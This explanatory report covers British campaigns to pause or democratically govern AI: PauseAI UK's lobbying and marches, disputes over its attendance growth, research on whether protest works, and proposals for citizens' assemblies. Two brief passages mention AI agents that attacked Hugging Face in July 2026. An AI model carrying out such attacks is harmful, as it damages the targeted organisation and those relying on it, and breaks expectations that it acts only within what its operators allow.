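Lobbying also led to the Commons debate of 10 December 2025. PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped to organise it and sent a memo to every MP. It took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs discuss subjects without voting on laws. Miller believes three MPs used his group's notes in their speeches. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled a PauseAI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Other efforts got less attention, such as a film screening in Parliament in October 2025 that drew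 two MPs, one peer and four or five staff.

Protest has mainly brought publicity and recruits. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and other groups, including Pull the Plug, marched past the offices of AI companies around King's Cross. According to PauseAI's press release (2026), more than 300 people came to demand that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. Several national and international newspapers covered the march, which is a lot of coverage for a protest of that size.

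Volunteer sign-ups worldwide doubled to about 100 a week after the July attack on Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports these figures, which srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits to the *Guardian*. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Protesters also gathered outside Downing Street on 16 September, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

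News about AI probably brought in most of these people. PauseAI expects AI progress to bring in most of its recruits and sees its own job as giving worried people something to do. The surge supports that view, because an organisation with chapters and a sign-up page already existed for them to join. It is weaker evidence that marches make people worried.

In November, PauseAI UK marched through London again. Yeni Şafak reported that "hundreds" took part and quoted marchers who wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems, followed by international regulation.

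### Is attendance doubling every seven months?

PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and its plan for a mass movement assumes that this will continue. A commenter on its funding appeal, who supported funding the group, objected to how it counted attendance. He argued that about half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug. Counting only people who marched for a pause, he put the turnouts at about 20, 20, 40 and 150, which did not look like steady doubling.

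Growth rates like this depend only on the first and last figures and the time between them, which here is the 27 months from November 2023 to February 2026. If the crowd grew from 20 to 300, it doubled 3.9 times, or once every 6.9 months. If it grew from 20 to 150, it doubled 2.9 times, or once every 9.3 months. Pull the Plug estimated that 500 people attended over the whole day in February, which gives a faster rate.

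| February 2026 turnout | Doubling time | A million marchers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500, everyone who came during the day | 5.8 months | Mid-2031 |
| 300, the crowd at its peak | 6.9 months | Late 2032 |
| 150, only those marching for a pause | 9.3 months | End of 2035 |

Miller accepted most of the criticism and said that nobody should take seven months as a precise number. But he thought 150 was too low, because many people had come for both groups. Registrations support him, since they cover only PauseAI. They roughly doubled in eight months, from just over 100 for a protest outside DeepMind in June 2025 to 227 for the February march. The commenter put the June turnout at 75 in one place and apparently used 40 in his series, while Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* says only "a few dozen".

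Four small protests can't establish an exponential trend. Attendance didn't grow between the first two, and most of the increase came in the last eight months. Miller said a poor turnout in February 2025 was due to his being busy, and that attendance always follows the work put into organising. If so, the numbers partly measure how hard he and his colleagues worked, and attendance will keep doubling only if the organisers' capacity does too.

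The November march doesn't help settle the argument, because a turnout of "hundreds" is consistent with both estimates. At seven months per doubling, 300 marchers in February would have grown to about 730 by November. At the commenter's slower rate, 150 would have grown to about 290.

### The chance of a million-person march

The same commenter estimated how likely the mass-march scenario was. He gave a 50 per cent chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10 per cent chance of an accident big enough to multiply the crowd, and a 10 per cent chance that the government would act on the protest. Multiplying these gives a 0.5 per cent chance.

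Miller replied that the last two numbers were not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He also put the chance of a large enough accident at 30 per cent. The probabilities can still be multiplied if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened, so the disagreement is over their values. Miller called the government's chance of acting "fairly high" but gave no figure, so the table uses 50 per cent as an illustration.

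| Growth continues | Large enough accident | Government acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% (the commenter's estimate) |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% (with Miller's figure for an accident) |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |

Even certainty about growth only doubles the commenter's estimate, while a government ready to act multiplies it by five. But a government ready to act after a disaster might do so without a march. If the chance of it acting were 50 per cent with a million people marching and 40 per cent without them, the march would add only 10 percentage points, and its contribution would fall from 7.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The commenter also asked how likely such a march would be without PauseAI, and whether Britain had enough influence to bring about a treaty.

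The growth rate also determines how much an accident would have to enlarge the crowd. If turnout doubles every seven months, PauseAI could expect about 10,000 marchers by February 2029, which the commenter took as a possible date for AI that outperforms top human experts. An accident would then have to multiply the crowd by 100. If turnout follows the slower series, PauseAI could expect only about 2,200 marchers, and an accident would have to multiply the crowd by about 450. The shocks of summer 2026 multiplied weekly sign-ups by about 14 at the peak, but the London march two months later still drew only hundreds. Those shocks killed nobody, however, so a deadly accident might bring out many more people.

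The calculation is also unfair to PauseAI because it counts only outcomes with at least a million marchers and a treaty. A crowd of 50,000 might win a weaker law, and the volunteer lobby could succeed without a large march.

### Research on whether protest works

PauseAI takes its view of what impresses politicians from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that protesters gain influence by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. *Demonstrating Power* (2017), by Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave, tested this by showing television news items about a demonstration to about 270 elected Belgian politicians, national and regional. The items varied in how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters appeared. Larger and more united crowds had the most effect. Politicians who saw them gave the issue more importance, moved towards the protesters' position and were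 more willing to act on it. Their existing views also strongly influenced their answers.

This is good evidence that politicians take notice of large protests, and it supports PauseAI's plan to grow around a single demand. But the researchers measured what politicians intended to do just after watching a clip. An MP may never see a report of a 300-person march. Any vote on AI would come months later, when an MP who did see one may have forgotten it and would also have party managers to satisfy.

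Disruptive protest may also increase support for more moderate groups in the same movement, which is known as a positive radical flank effect. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is consistent with a radical flank effect. However, the study had no comparison group that missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit was under way at the same time.

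Experiments can rule out that kind of coincidence. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, had this effect, but radical demands alone did not.

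In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments in which radical actions, such as blocking roads and vandalism, reduced support for the movement that used them. In five of the six, support for the cause also fell. A moderate group can therefore gain members while the law it wants becomes less popular.

These results may not carry over well to AI, because a contrast between moderates and radicals helps only if the public can tell them apart. Half of the people in the British survey already supported Friends of the Earth, but probably few Britons could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI or Pull the Plug. Someone who confuses the three may blame PauseAI when another group blocks a road.

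The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is the most encouraging precedent. In the mid-1980s few Europeans had heard of the technology, and politicians ignored it. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, the major British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and from 1999 the EU approved no new GM crops for several years.

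Small protests got a lot of coverage, including one in which activists dressed as superheroes took over an office of the seed company Monsanto. Other activists destroyed crops in test fields, which made trials more expensive, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The campaign also benefited from events that had little to do with the safety of GM food, such as the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. This suggests that the shock AI campaigners are waiting for need not be a disaster caused by AI.

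But the GM campaigners had advantages that PauseAI lacks. Green parties sat in several governments. Supermarkets could switch suppliers at little cost, and shoppers lost almost nothing, whereas many people now use AI every day. A country that banned GM crops kept them out of its own fields, but a British ban would not stop an American or Chinese company from building a dangerous model. This is also only one campaign, chosen partly because it succeeded, and a fair test would include protest movements that failed.

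### Does protest make AI safety look unserious?

Some people who work on AI safety fear that protests will undo years of work to make extinction a respectable subject. The most extreme protests are easy to caricature. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes a 30-day hunger strike that Guido Reichstadter began outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco in September 2025. The press covered the strike, but the company did not respond. Reichstadter helped to found Stop AI. Through PauseAI, which does not allow direct action, he had met another activist who favoured civil resistance.

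Violence could do much more damage. After an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, a critic quoted in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) said that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. In the same article, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing violent groups with those that ask for regulation or a pause.

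PauseAI tries to distinguish itself clearly from radical groups. It requires non-violence, keeps its tone moderate and uses marches to show how many people care. Many of its members had never campaigned before, which it considers an advantage because they look like ordinary voters. According to Formosa Deportiva, Fournes calls disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive" because the companies could then dismiss the whole movement as criminal. This is stricter than the radical flank experiments require, but it makes sense for a group that the public might mistake for the radicals.

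PauseAI also argues that a public movement against AI will exist whether or not researchers want one. If nobody organises worried people around a peaceful demand, some will join groups with vaguer grievances or worse methods. Lubrano made a similar point in October, saying more people could turn to violence if demands for accountability went unmet.

The politicians who signed the DeepMind letter evidently did not find PauseAI too embarrassing to work with. Others may have avoided it for that reason, and a list of signatures can't show how many. One supporter at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, noted that the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. He suspected that people who want AI to slow down still don't want to be associated with the group. PauseAI answers such comparisons by saying that collecting signatures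 is shallower work than training people to recruit their friends and colleagues, as it does.

Looking respectable may also blur the message. A marcher in February complained that PauseAI UK's speaker never mentioned extinction, although the group says that having its demand in its name keeps it from drifting towards easier causes. A founder of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much more about other AI problems. Talking about jobs and data centres will probably draw larger crowds, but they will still have to agree on what they want, because the Belgian experiment suggests that politicians respond to unity as well as numbers.

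## The case for citizens' assemblies on AI

Campaigners for citizens' assemblies mostly object to how the government makes decisions about AI, whereas lobbyists and protesters already know what they want it to do. Companies develop AI, ministers promote it, and the people whose jobs and public services it will change have little say beyond a vote every few years. The campaigners want the government to put questions about AI to a group of ordinary people, brief them properly and act on their answers, although nobody can know what those answers will be.

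### Why ask people chosen by lottery?

Part of the case is moral. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, argue that ethical decisions about a technology belong to the people it affects, not to the companies that sell or install it. Both work for Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data and AI. An engineer can estimate how often a system for screening benefit claims will make mistakes, but is no better placed than anyone else to say how many wrongly refused claims a country should tolerate. Experts may likewise be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but everyone would suffer it, so everyone has a stake in deciding whether better medicines are worth that chance.

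The lottery also makes the members independent. A company can see which MPs sit on a committee and court them for years. It can't do that with assembly members, because nobody knows who they are until the draw, and when the assembly ends they go home, with no seat to defend and no party managers to please. They owe nothing to campaigners either, so a minister might take a demand for strict limits more seriously from them than from ControlAI or PauseAI. Davies claims in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that public participation makes policy more resistant to capture, meaning control by the industry it is supposed to regulate. However, the lottery protects only the members, so companies can still lobby whoever writes the question, chooses the speakers or funds the assembly.

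Supporters also think an assembly's opinion is worth more than a poll or a march because its members have had to reconcile their own wishes. In a 2025 Swiss survey, published in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 70 per cent of respondents wanted strict public control over AI development, while 63 per cent agreed that AI makes life simpler and more practical. An assembly has to agree on proposals that both its more enthusiastic and more worried members can accept. The non-profit DemocracyNext describes the aim as finding common ground that a large majority supports, without the win-or-lose contest of ordinary politics.

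### Pull the Plug and Assemble

Pull the Plug has turned this argument into a demand on the British government. According to Transformer, Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken and former film story editor Harry Atkinson launched the group at the end of 2025. On its *About Us* page, the group calls itself a non-violent grassroots movement and denies that it is against AI. It wants the government to fund binding citizens' assemblies, in which "juries of ordinary people, informed by experts" would make decisions about AI, and then to implement those decisions. The group says it will set up an assembly itself if ministers would rather listen to industry lobbyists. Sceptics would then ask whether a campaign group had chosen the speakers fairly.

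Most of Pull the Plug's work is typical of a young protest group. Its site lists five people, who handle the press, fundraising, the website, a YouTube channel and campaigning. They campaign in universities, plan national demonstrations, train volunteers and look for ways to support local opponents of data centres. The march of 28 February 2026, which the group organised with PauseAI, ended in a church hall in Bloomsbury, where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups over free food and hot drinks. This was a people's assembly, open to anyone, and not the kind of citizens' assembly the group wants from the government.

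Pull the Plug's demand doesn't specify what an assembly should decide, and the press release for the march, from PauseAI (2026), describes the group as focused on the harms that current AI products do to society. Lurken told Transformer that people who worry about current harms and people who worry about extinction both make good points, and she described the extreme scenarios as less likely but very serious. If ministers granted the demand, the first assembly might spend its time on jobs, copyright and data centres. Transformer also doubts that assemblies would have much influence, since earlier movements on climate and economics asked for them and rarely got far.

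Assemble, which ran the discussion after the march, wants assemblies on every subject to be a permanent part of British politics. Roger Hallam, who co-founded both Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, set it up in March 2024 with a small group of Just Stop Oil activists, according to Waging Nonviolence (2025). It holds local assemblies around the country. In the 2024 general election it supported and funded 26 independent candidates, who by Assemble's count won 60,000 votes in total, or about 2,300 each.

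Assemble's main project is the House of the People, a national citizens' assembly that it convenes without the government. The first sitting, in July 2025, had 100 people, and Assemble scheduled a four-day second sitting for February 2026. On the lottery entry form, Assemble invites anyone in the UK to apply and promises to weight the draw by age, region, gender, income, ethnicity and disability. This is weaker than writing to random addresses, because only people who have come across Assemble will find the form. The organisers also have a political purpose. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), one of the facilitators presents assemblies as an alternative to the "far-right path" he believes Britain is on. A voter on the right might reasonably hesitate to apply or to trust the result.

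### Local assemblies, global assemblies and docking points

The professional organisations that promote assemblies are less confrontational. DemocracyNext's founder, Claudia Chwalisz, helped design permanent citizens' assemblies in Paris and in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. Her organisation argues that people disagree about which harms of AI matter most and who should regulate them, and that experts can't settle these political questions alone. It cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies for public decisions by November 2021. But few of those were about AI, and DemocracyNext had no active project on AI when it published the argument.

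Supporters disagree about the level at which assemblies on AI should operate. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, favour cities and regions. A local assembly has an authority to report to, whereas no public body can enforce a global assembly's decisions. Tennison and Davies add that the right decision about AI depends on the place. Residents may welcome software that sends police patrols to streets with many burglaries, but object when the police use similar software to stop and search people in ethnic minority neighbourhoods. Local assemblies work well for decisions about how a council or a hospital uses AI. They do much less to address concerns about superintelligence, because no council can stop a company in California from training a model.

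Connected by Data has therefore also worked on the global level. Its 2024 options paper, Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, sets out five ways to organise it:

- Citizens review the results of AI summits and international scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly deals only with AI.
- Organisers hold separate dialogues around the world and combine the results.
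- Software gathers and sorts the views of a very large number of people.
- Assemblies that already exist for other purposes take on AI as a topic.

The first and last are the easiest to start, because they add citizens to something that is happening anyway. A single global assembly would give a clearer message, but someone would have to recruit members in dozens of countries, translate for them and decide who sets the agenda. Separate dialogues avoid some of that work, but the organisers have to merge the conclusions of groups that may have answered different questions. Collecting views by software reaches the most people, but it leaves out those who are not online and gives the rest little time to deliberate.

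The most ambitious proposal is for a global assembly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed at its launch in New York in September 2024. It was to begin with climate and take up AI in early 2026. Patel and Wilson, who both help to run it, argue that national regulation mostly reacts to harm after it has happened. They also think that protest movements will find AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, because it spreads faster, states control it less and hundreds of millions of people already find it useful. The plan for an AI assembly has fallen behind schedule. Connected by Data reports in its *Annual Report 2025–26* that it helped the Iswe Foundation, which Wilson heads, plan how to raise the money for one.

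Public discussions of AI already take place in many countries, but institutions have no procedure for receiving the results. In July 2026, Davies and colleagues from three other organisations published a white paper asking the bodies that govern AI to create "docking points", where they would hear public recommendations, consider them and respond. For example, the United Nations could reserve a session for public recommendations at its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met that month in Geneva, and publish a reply to each one. A docking point would give assemblies much less power than Pull the Plug wants, since the institution could still refuse their recommendations, although its refusal would be on record.

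The evidence behind the proposal is a collection of more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). That averages about 2,500 people per project, so the total must include exercises far larger than a citizens' assembly, in which people probably had much less time to deliberate. Davies claims there is clear evidence that participation can cut through "geopolitical and corporate gridlock", but the size of the collection shows only that people are willing to take part. The campaign hopes hundreds of community assemblies will feed into the next UN dialogue, but according to Connected by Data (2026), its next steps had no dedicated budget in late July.

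### What assemblies on AI have concluded

Besides a British assembly in 2026, at least three groups of randomly selected citizens have discussed AI over several days. A government body convened only one of them, and that one also covered other topics.

| | People's Panel on AI | Swiss assembly | European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 40 | About 150 |
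| Length | 4 days | 4 days over two weekends | 3 sessions over three months |
| Convener | Connected by Data | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | European Commission |
| Result | 7 recommendations | 20 proposals | 23 recommendations |
| Official response | None in the conveners' account | None in the final report | The Commission will use them to inform its work |

The People's Panel met in November 2023, alongside the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for assemblies, selected members on traits that included their familiarity with AI and how deprived their area was. They went to public events around the summit, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. The summit was about the dangers of frontier AI, so the members had certainly heard of catastrophic risk. Two of their seven recommendations bear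 on that risk. One was for a global governing body for AI, and the other was for something like an aircraft's flight recorder in AI models, which would protect trade secrets but share information when things go wrong. The other five dealt with matters such as retraining workers, raising public awareness and involving citizens in later decisions. The panel had only 11 members, so little can be read into the numbers.

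The Swiss assembly is better documented. EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered its survey, 177, or 2.5 per cent of those invited, were willing to give up four days. These volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The second lottery, which chose the final group from these volunteers, reduced the political gap but overcorrected the educational one. People with degrees were 44 per cent of the respondents, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final group.

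The members met in November 2025 and spent the first weekend hearing from speakers and sorting their concerns into eight groups of issues. On the second weekend, they chose five issues and wrote proposals for each. They asked for a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose systems cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit whether AI users follow ethical rules. The introduction to their report describes AI as a "good servant, bad master" and includes a call for limits on its power to make decisions autonomously.

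None of the 20 proposals deals with catastrophe, although 63 per cent of the people in the earlier survey worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 per cent of their choices for political priorities, almost level with ethics and transparency, which came second. The programme gave the assembly's members little reason to consider the danger, though they may have done so and decided that other things were more urgent. According to the EPFL AI Center, the talks covered the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models, national independence in technology, and regulation, a list that does not include loss of control. Campaigners who want an assembly to discuss extinction would have to persuade the convener to put it on the programme.

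The convener may also have influenced the assembly in less obvious ways. The head of the EPFL AI Center gave the opening lecture, and one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research at universities, with EPFL as the first example. The members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted developers of AI in the survey taken before the assembly met. Still, if a technology company organised an assembly in the same way and it recommended funding for that company, few people would find its recommendations convincing.

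The European panel had the most official standing. Its members came from all 27 EU countries and delivered their recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. She said the recommendations reinforced the Commission's commitment to safer online spaces. The Brussels Times lists AI among the topics, along with disinformation, media literacy and social cohesion, but does not mention catastrophic risk. The Commission said the proposals would build on its European Democracy Shield, presented in November 2025, so it will be hard to tell which later measures came from the panel and which the Commission had already planned.

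Participants in several of these exercises became more positive about AI, which should interest anyone who hopes that an assembly will restrain the AI industry. On average, the Swiss members left with a more favourable view of AI, and the change was statistically significant. The members of the People's Panel began fearful and ended up more hopeful. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. This poll provides stronger evidence because it had a control group. Participants considered the use of AI to resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and help with parole decisions, and became more supportive of its use overall.

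These discussions were mostly about ordinary uses of AI, and a person can grow to like translation software while still wanting a ban on superintelligence. Some of the reassurance also rested on limitations that AI no longer has. Tennison and Davies report that members of the People's Panel found ChatGPT less magical once they learned that it couldn't answer questions about the day's weather, but current AI assistants can look this up.

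### How often do governments adopt the recommendations?

The most widely cited figures come from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), a study of 289 deliberative processes on all kinds of subjects. It had data on implementation for only 55 of them. Public authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of those 55, all of them in 36 per cent, and none in 11 per cent.

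The missing cases could change those high rates considerably. The 76 per cent amounts to 42 processes. If authorities did as well in the other 234, the overall rate would stay the same, but if they ignored most of the recommendations in every one of those, it would fall to 15 per cent. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, because councils are more likely to publish what happened to an assembly's recommendations if they carried them out. Most of the processes were also local or regional. A mayor who asks residents where to put a cycle lane can usually build it, whereas a minister who wants to restrict AI companies has to get a law through Parliament and overcome opposition from a powerful industry.

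Adoption of recommendations is hard to measure even with complete records. A simple percentage treats all recommendations as equal, though they differ enormously in size. Suppose the Swiss government adopted 15 of the 20 proposals, including all those for festivals, courses and awareness campaigns, but rejected the AI office, the tax on job losses, the audit body and two others. Its adoption rate would be 75 per cent, but little would change for AI companies. Vague proposals raise the rate further, because almost any government can claim that it already promotes "inclusive collaboration", as the People's Panel asked. Governments also tend to count a recommendation as accepted when they announce a policy, which may be years before they carry it out, if they do so at all.

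*Cherry-picking participation* (2018), by Joan Font and colleagues, avoided some of these problems by tracing 571 individual proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Most of these processes did not select participants by lottery. A proposal's chances depended heavily on its cost, how far it challenged existing policy and how much support it had within the municipality. A binding limit on frontier AI would do badly on the first two, because it would cost money, deter investment and reverse the British government's policy of relying on voluntary agreements. The general adoption rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an assembly's most ambitious recommendations on AI would be adopted.

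### Is the public too misinformed?

Some people who take AI risk seriously think binding assemblies would be a disaster. They point out that large parts of the public have been wrong about vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and see no reason to expect better judgement about a technology that is harder to understand. PauseAI is encouraged by the opposition to GM crops, but these critics see that opposition as an example of what goes wrong when governments follow public opinion on science.

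Supporters reply that this is an argument against referendums, since assembly members get days of briefing and can study the subject in a way that few voters do. The deliberative poll partly supports this reply. Its control group makes it likely that the learning and discussion changed people's opinions, though not necessarily for the better. Most of the MPs who would otherwise decide have no training in AI either, and ControlAI campaigns on the assumption that a single meeting can teach them enough to take a position.

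Briefing works less well where the experts disagree. An organiser can invite speakers who represent a strong scientific consensus on vaccines, whereas on extinction from AI, one eminent scientist will tell the members that it is a serious possibility and another that it is science fiction. Forty people can't settle that dispute in four days, and they may just side with the more likeable speaker. A fair programme would have to explain why the experts disagree, which takes longer than presenting the two positions. The members would then have to decide what to do without knowing which side is right. Ministers face the same uncertainty, and the members might handle it just as well.

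### Why should anyone else accept the result?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that supporters' claim that assembly members are well informed undermines their claim that the assembly mirrors the population. Members resemble the public when they arrive, but by the end they have heard evidence that hardly anyone else has heard, and some have changed their minds, while people outside the assembly still hold their old opinions. This problem would remain even if every member understood AI perfectly. A citizen who disagrees with the outcome did not choose the members, cannot vote them out, and has no particular reason to think she would have ended up on the winning side. Lafont describes having to obey them anyway as blind deference.

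Members of the Swiss assembly came to like AI more, but someone in Lausanne who was never invited and still distrusts AI has no reason to change her mind just because 40 strangers did. She could read their report and be convinced by its arguments, but then the assembly's composition would hardly matter.

People do accept the verdicts of juries they didn't choose, and members of the People's Panel compared their work to jury service. But a jury applies the law to one defendant, and a higher court can overturn a conviction, whereas a binding assembly on AI would make rules for the whole country. A better answer, from Pull the Plug, is that a handful of American companies that nobody in Britain elected already make such decisions. An assembly would certainly be more democratic than a company's board, but for Lafont the relevant alternative is Parliament, whose members the public can remove.

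Her objection applies mainly to binding assemblies. She supports assemblies that challenge a government's decisions or draw attention to a neglected issue, because the public can weigh their reasons and nobody has to defer to them. Ministers can easily ignore an advisory assembly, but the binding kind that Pull the Plug demands is much harder to justify.

### Can an assembly keep up with AI?

Assemblies are slow. The Swiss assembly met for four days, but its report came out three months later. Climate Assembly UK first met more than six months after MPs commissioned it. By contrast, the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so within days, and companies release new models every few weeks. An assembly that hears evidence in spring could publish its recommendations in autumn about systems no longer in use.

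DemocracyNext suggests that the time deliberation takes may be an advantage, as an intentional way to "slow things down just enough" for decisions to be legitimate and safe. However, an assembly slows down only the people who are waiting for its answer. AI companies can keep training models while the members deliberate, and a minister who dislikes regulation can use the assembly as a reason to postpone a bill. The delay would improve safety only if the companies also had to wait.

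How much an assembly's slowness matters depends on what the government asks it to do. Governing AI involves at least four kinds of work: setting values and the acceptable level of risk, finding out what went wrong in a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether the people in charge behaved properly. Assemblies are well suited to setting values and judging conduct, because these are questions about what a society wants and whether officials respected it, and the answers don't go out of date with each new model. An assembly should not investigate incidents, which requires specialists, quick work and sometimes access to information that could help an attacker. In an emergency, officials have to act at once, but an assembly could decide beforehand what they are allowed to do.

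The "kill switch" in Sobel's shutdown amendment would be a good subject for such an assembly. In an emergency, engineers would have to tell the minister what the system was doing, but an assembly could consider other questions months earlier: how strong the evidence must be before she orders a shutdown, how long it may last without a vote in Parliament, and which services must stay online even at some risk. After a shutdown, a second assembly could examine whether she had kept to those limits.

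Value judgments still require some facts, because the right amount of caution depends on how likely a disaster is. Members could deal with this by making conditional recommendations, for instance that the government halt the training of any system if its AI Security Institute puts the chance of losing control above one in a thousand. The members would choose the threshold and the institute would have to estimate the risk, though it may not yet be able to do so with anything like that precision.

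## Do assemblies help or hinder lobbying and protest?

PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Assemble and other groups marched through King's Cross on 28 February 2026 with different aims. PauseAI described the march as the first by a coalition of AI activist groups. The usual estimate of the crowd is 300. Real Media, a small news site, reported "a couple of hundred", while an Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which no other account supports.

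The marchers had little in common except unease about AI. Transformer's reporter met picture-book authors and illustrators who feared for their work, a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, and a computing graduate who mainly feared human extinction. Many people mentioned data centres. The speakers were just as varied. Rachael Kent, who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power. The philosopher Tom Stoneham said that 140 planned data centres had requested 50 gigawatts of electricity, more than Britain's peak demand on the coldest day that month. Mad Youth Organise, one of the supporting groups, wanted a tax on big technology companies to pay for mental health programmes.

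### One march, two demands

PauseAI wanted the chief executive of every AI company to declare support for a "pause in principle", meaning that the company would stop if all the others stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that everyone kept to a treaty. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as having already agreed. Pull the Plug's demand was more open-ended, since it wanted the government to call binding citizens' assemblies and carry out whatever they decided.

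Protesters could make both demands at one march because different people would have to meet them. A chief executive can promise to join a pause whether or not a minister calls an assembly. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the crowd that the groups disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer linked the two demands more closely. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) asks for a pause "long enough for people to decide together what we are building".

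PauseAI wants the pause to last until developers know how to build powerful AI safely, but the volunteer's version would end once the public has made up its mind, which could be years earlier. The marchers didn't have to settle this difference because no pause was in place.

Assemble ran the people's assembly that followed. The event's sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, invited people to discuss what they wanted a world with AI to look like. Participants sat at about a dozen tables, each with a facilitator, and one person from each table then summarised its conversation for the room. According to Real Media, dozens of people took part and produced a movement-building strategy that Pull the Plug would promote. PauseAI's press release called the event "citizens' assembly-style", though anyone could walk in.

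Extinction, the reason for PauseAI's demand, was not an especially prominent concern there. One participant recalled a table where half the people worried about it most, but in the final summary it was only the first item on a long list. Another table reported that everyone could agree on letting people hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. Open discussions among people with different worries tend to end this way because they can all accept a small proposal more easily than a drastic one.

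### The march planned for 5 December

Pull the Plug has called a second March Against the Machines for 5 December 2026, starting outside the BBC. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. It asks the government to regulate AI and "listen to the people", but doesn't ask for a pause or name PauseAI UK as a partner. PauseAI UK held its own march in November. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three of those marchers, who all feared that AI could wipe out humanity.

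Two marches within a few weeks of each other don't prove that the coalition has split. Pull the Plug has invited any organisation concerned about AI, and PauseAI's members may well attend. But a trade union bloc will probably care more about jobs than about superintelligence, so the December crowd may be larger than a march for a pause would draw, but less interested in a pause.

The plan also includes a people's assembly at 4 p.m., with a narrower task than the one in February. According to Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI*, it will discuss the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI" and the "democratic people's mandate" they provide. If it goes ahead, marchers will take their demands from a citizens' assembly instead of only calling for one. But they will still be a self-selected group, free to promote the recommendations they like and ignore the rest.

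### What campaigners could gain from an assembly

Campaigners who disagree about which law they want may still agree to let an assembly consider the question. An illustrator worried about copyright and a programmer worried about extinction can both ask for one, because each expects a fair hearing to favour their side. *One Year of PauseAI UK* calls the February march a success for coalition-building between the AI ethics and AI safety camps, historically opponents. However, PauseAI managed this without adopting Pull the Plug's demand for an assembly. The coalition rested on a shared wish to slow AI down, and its members didn't have to agree about the assembly.

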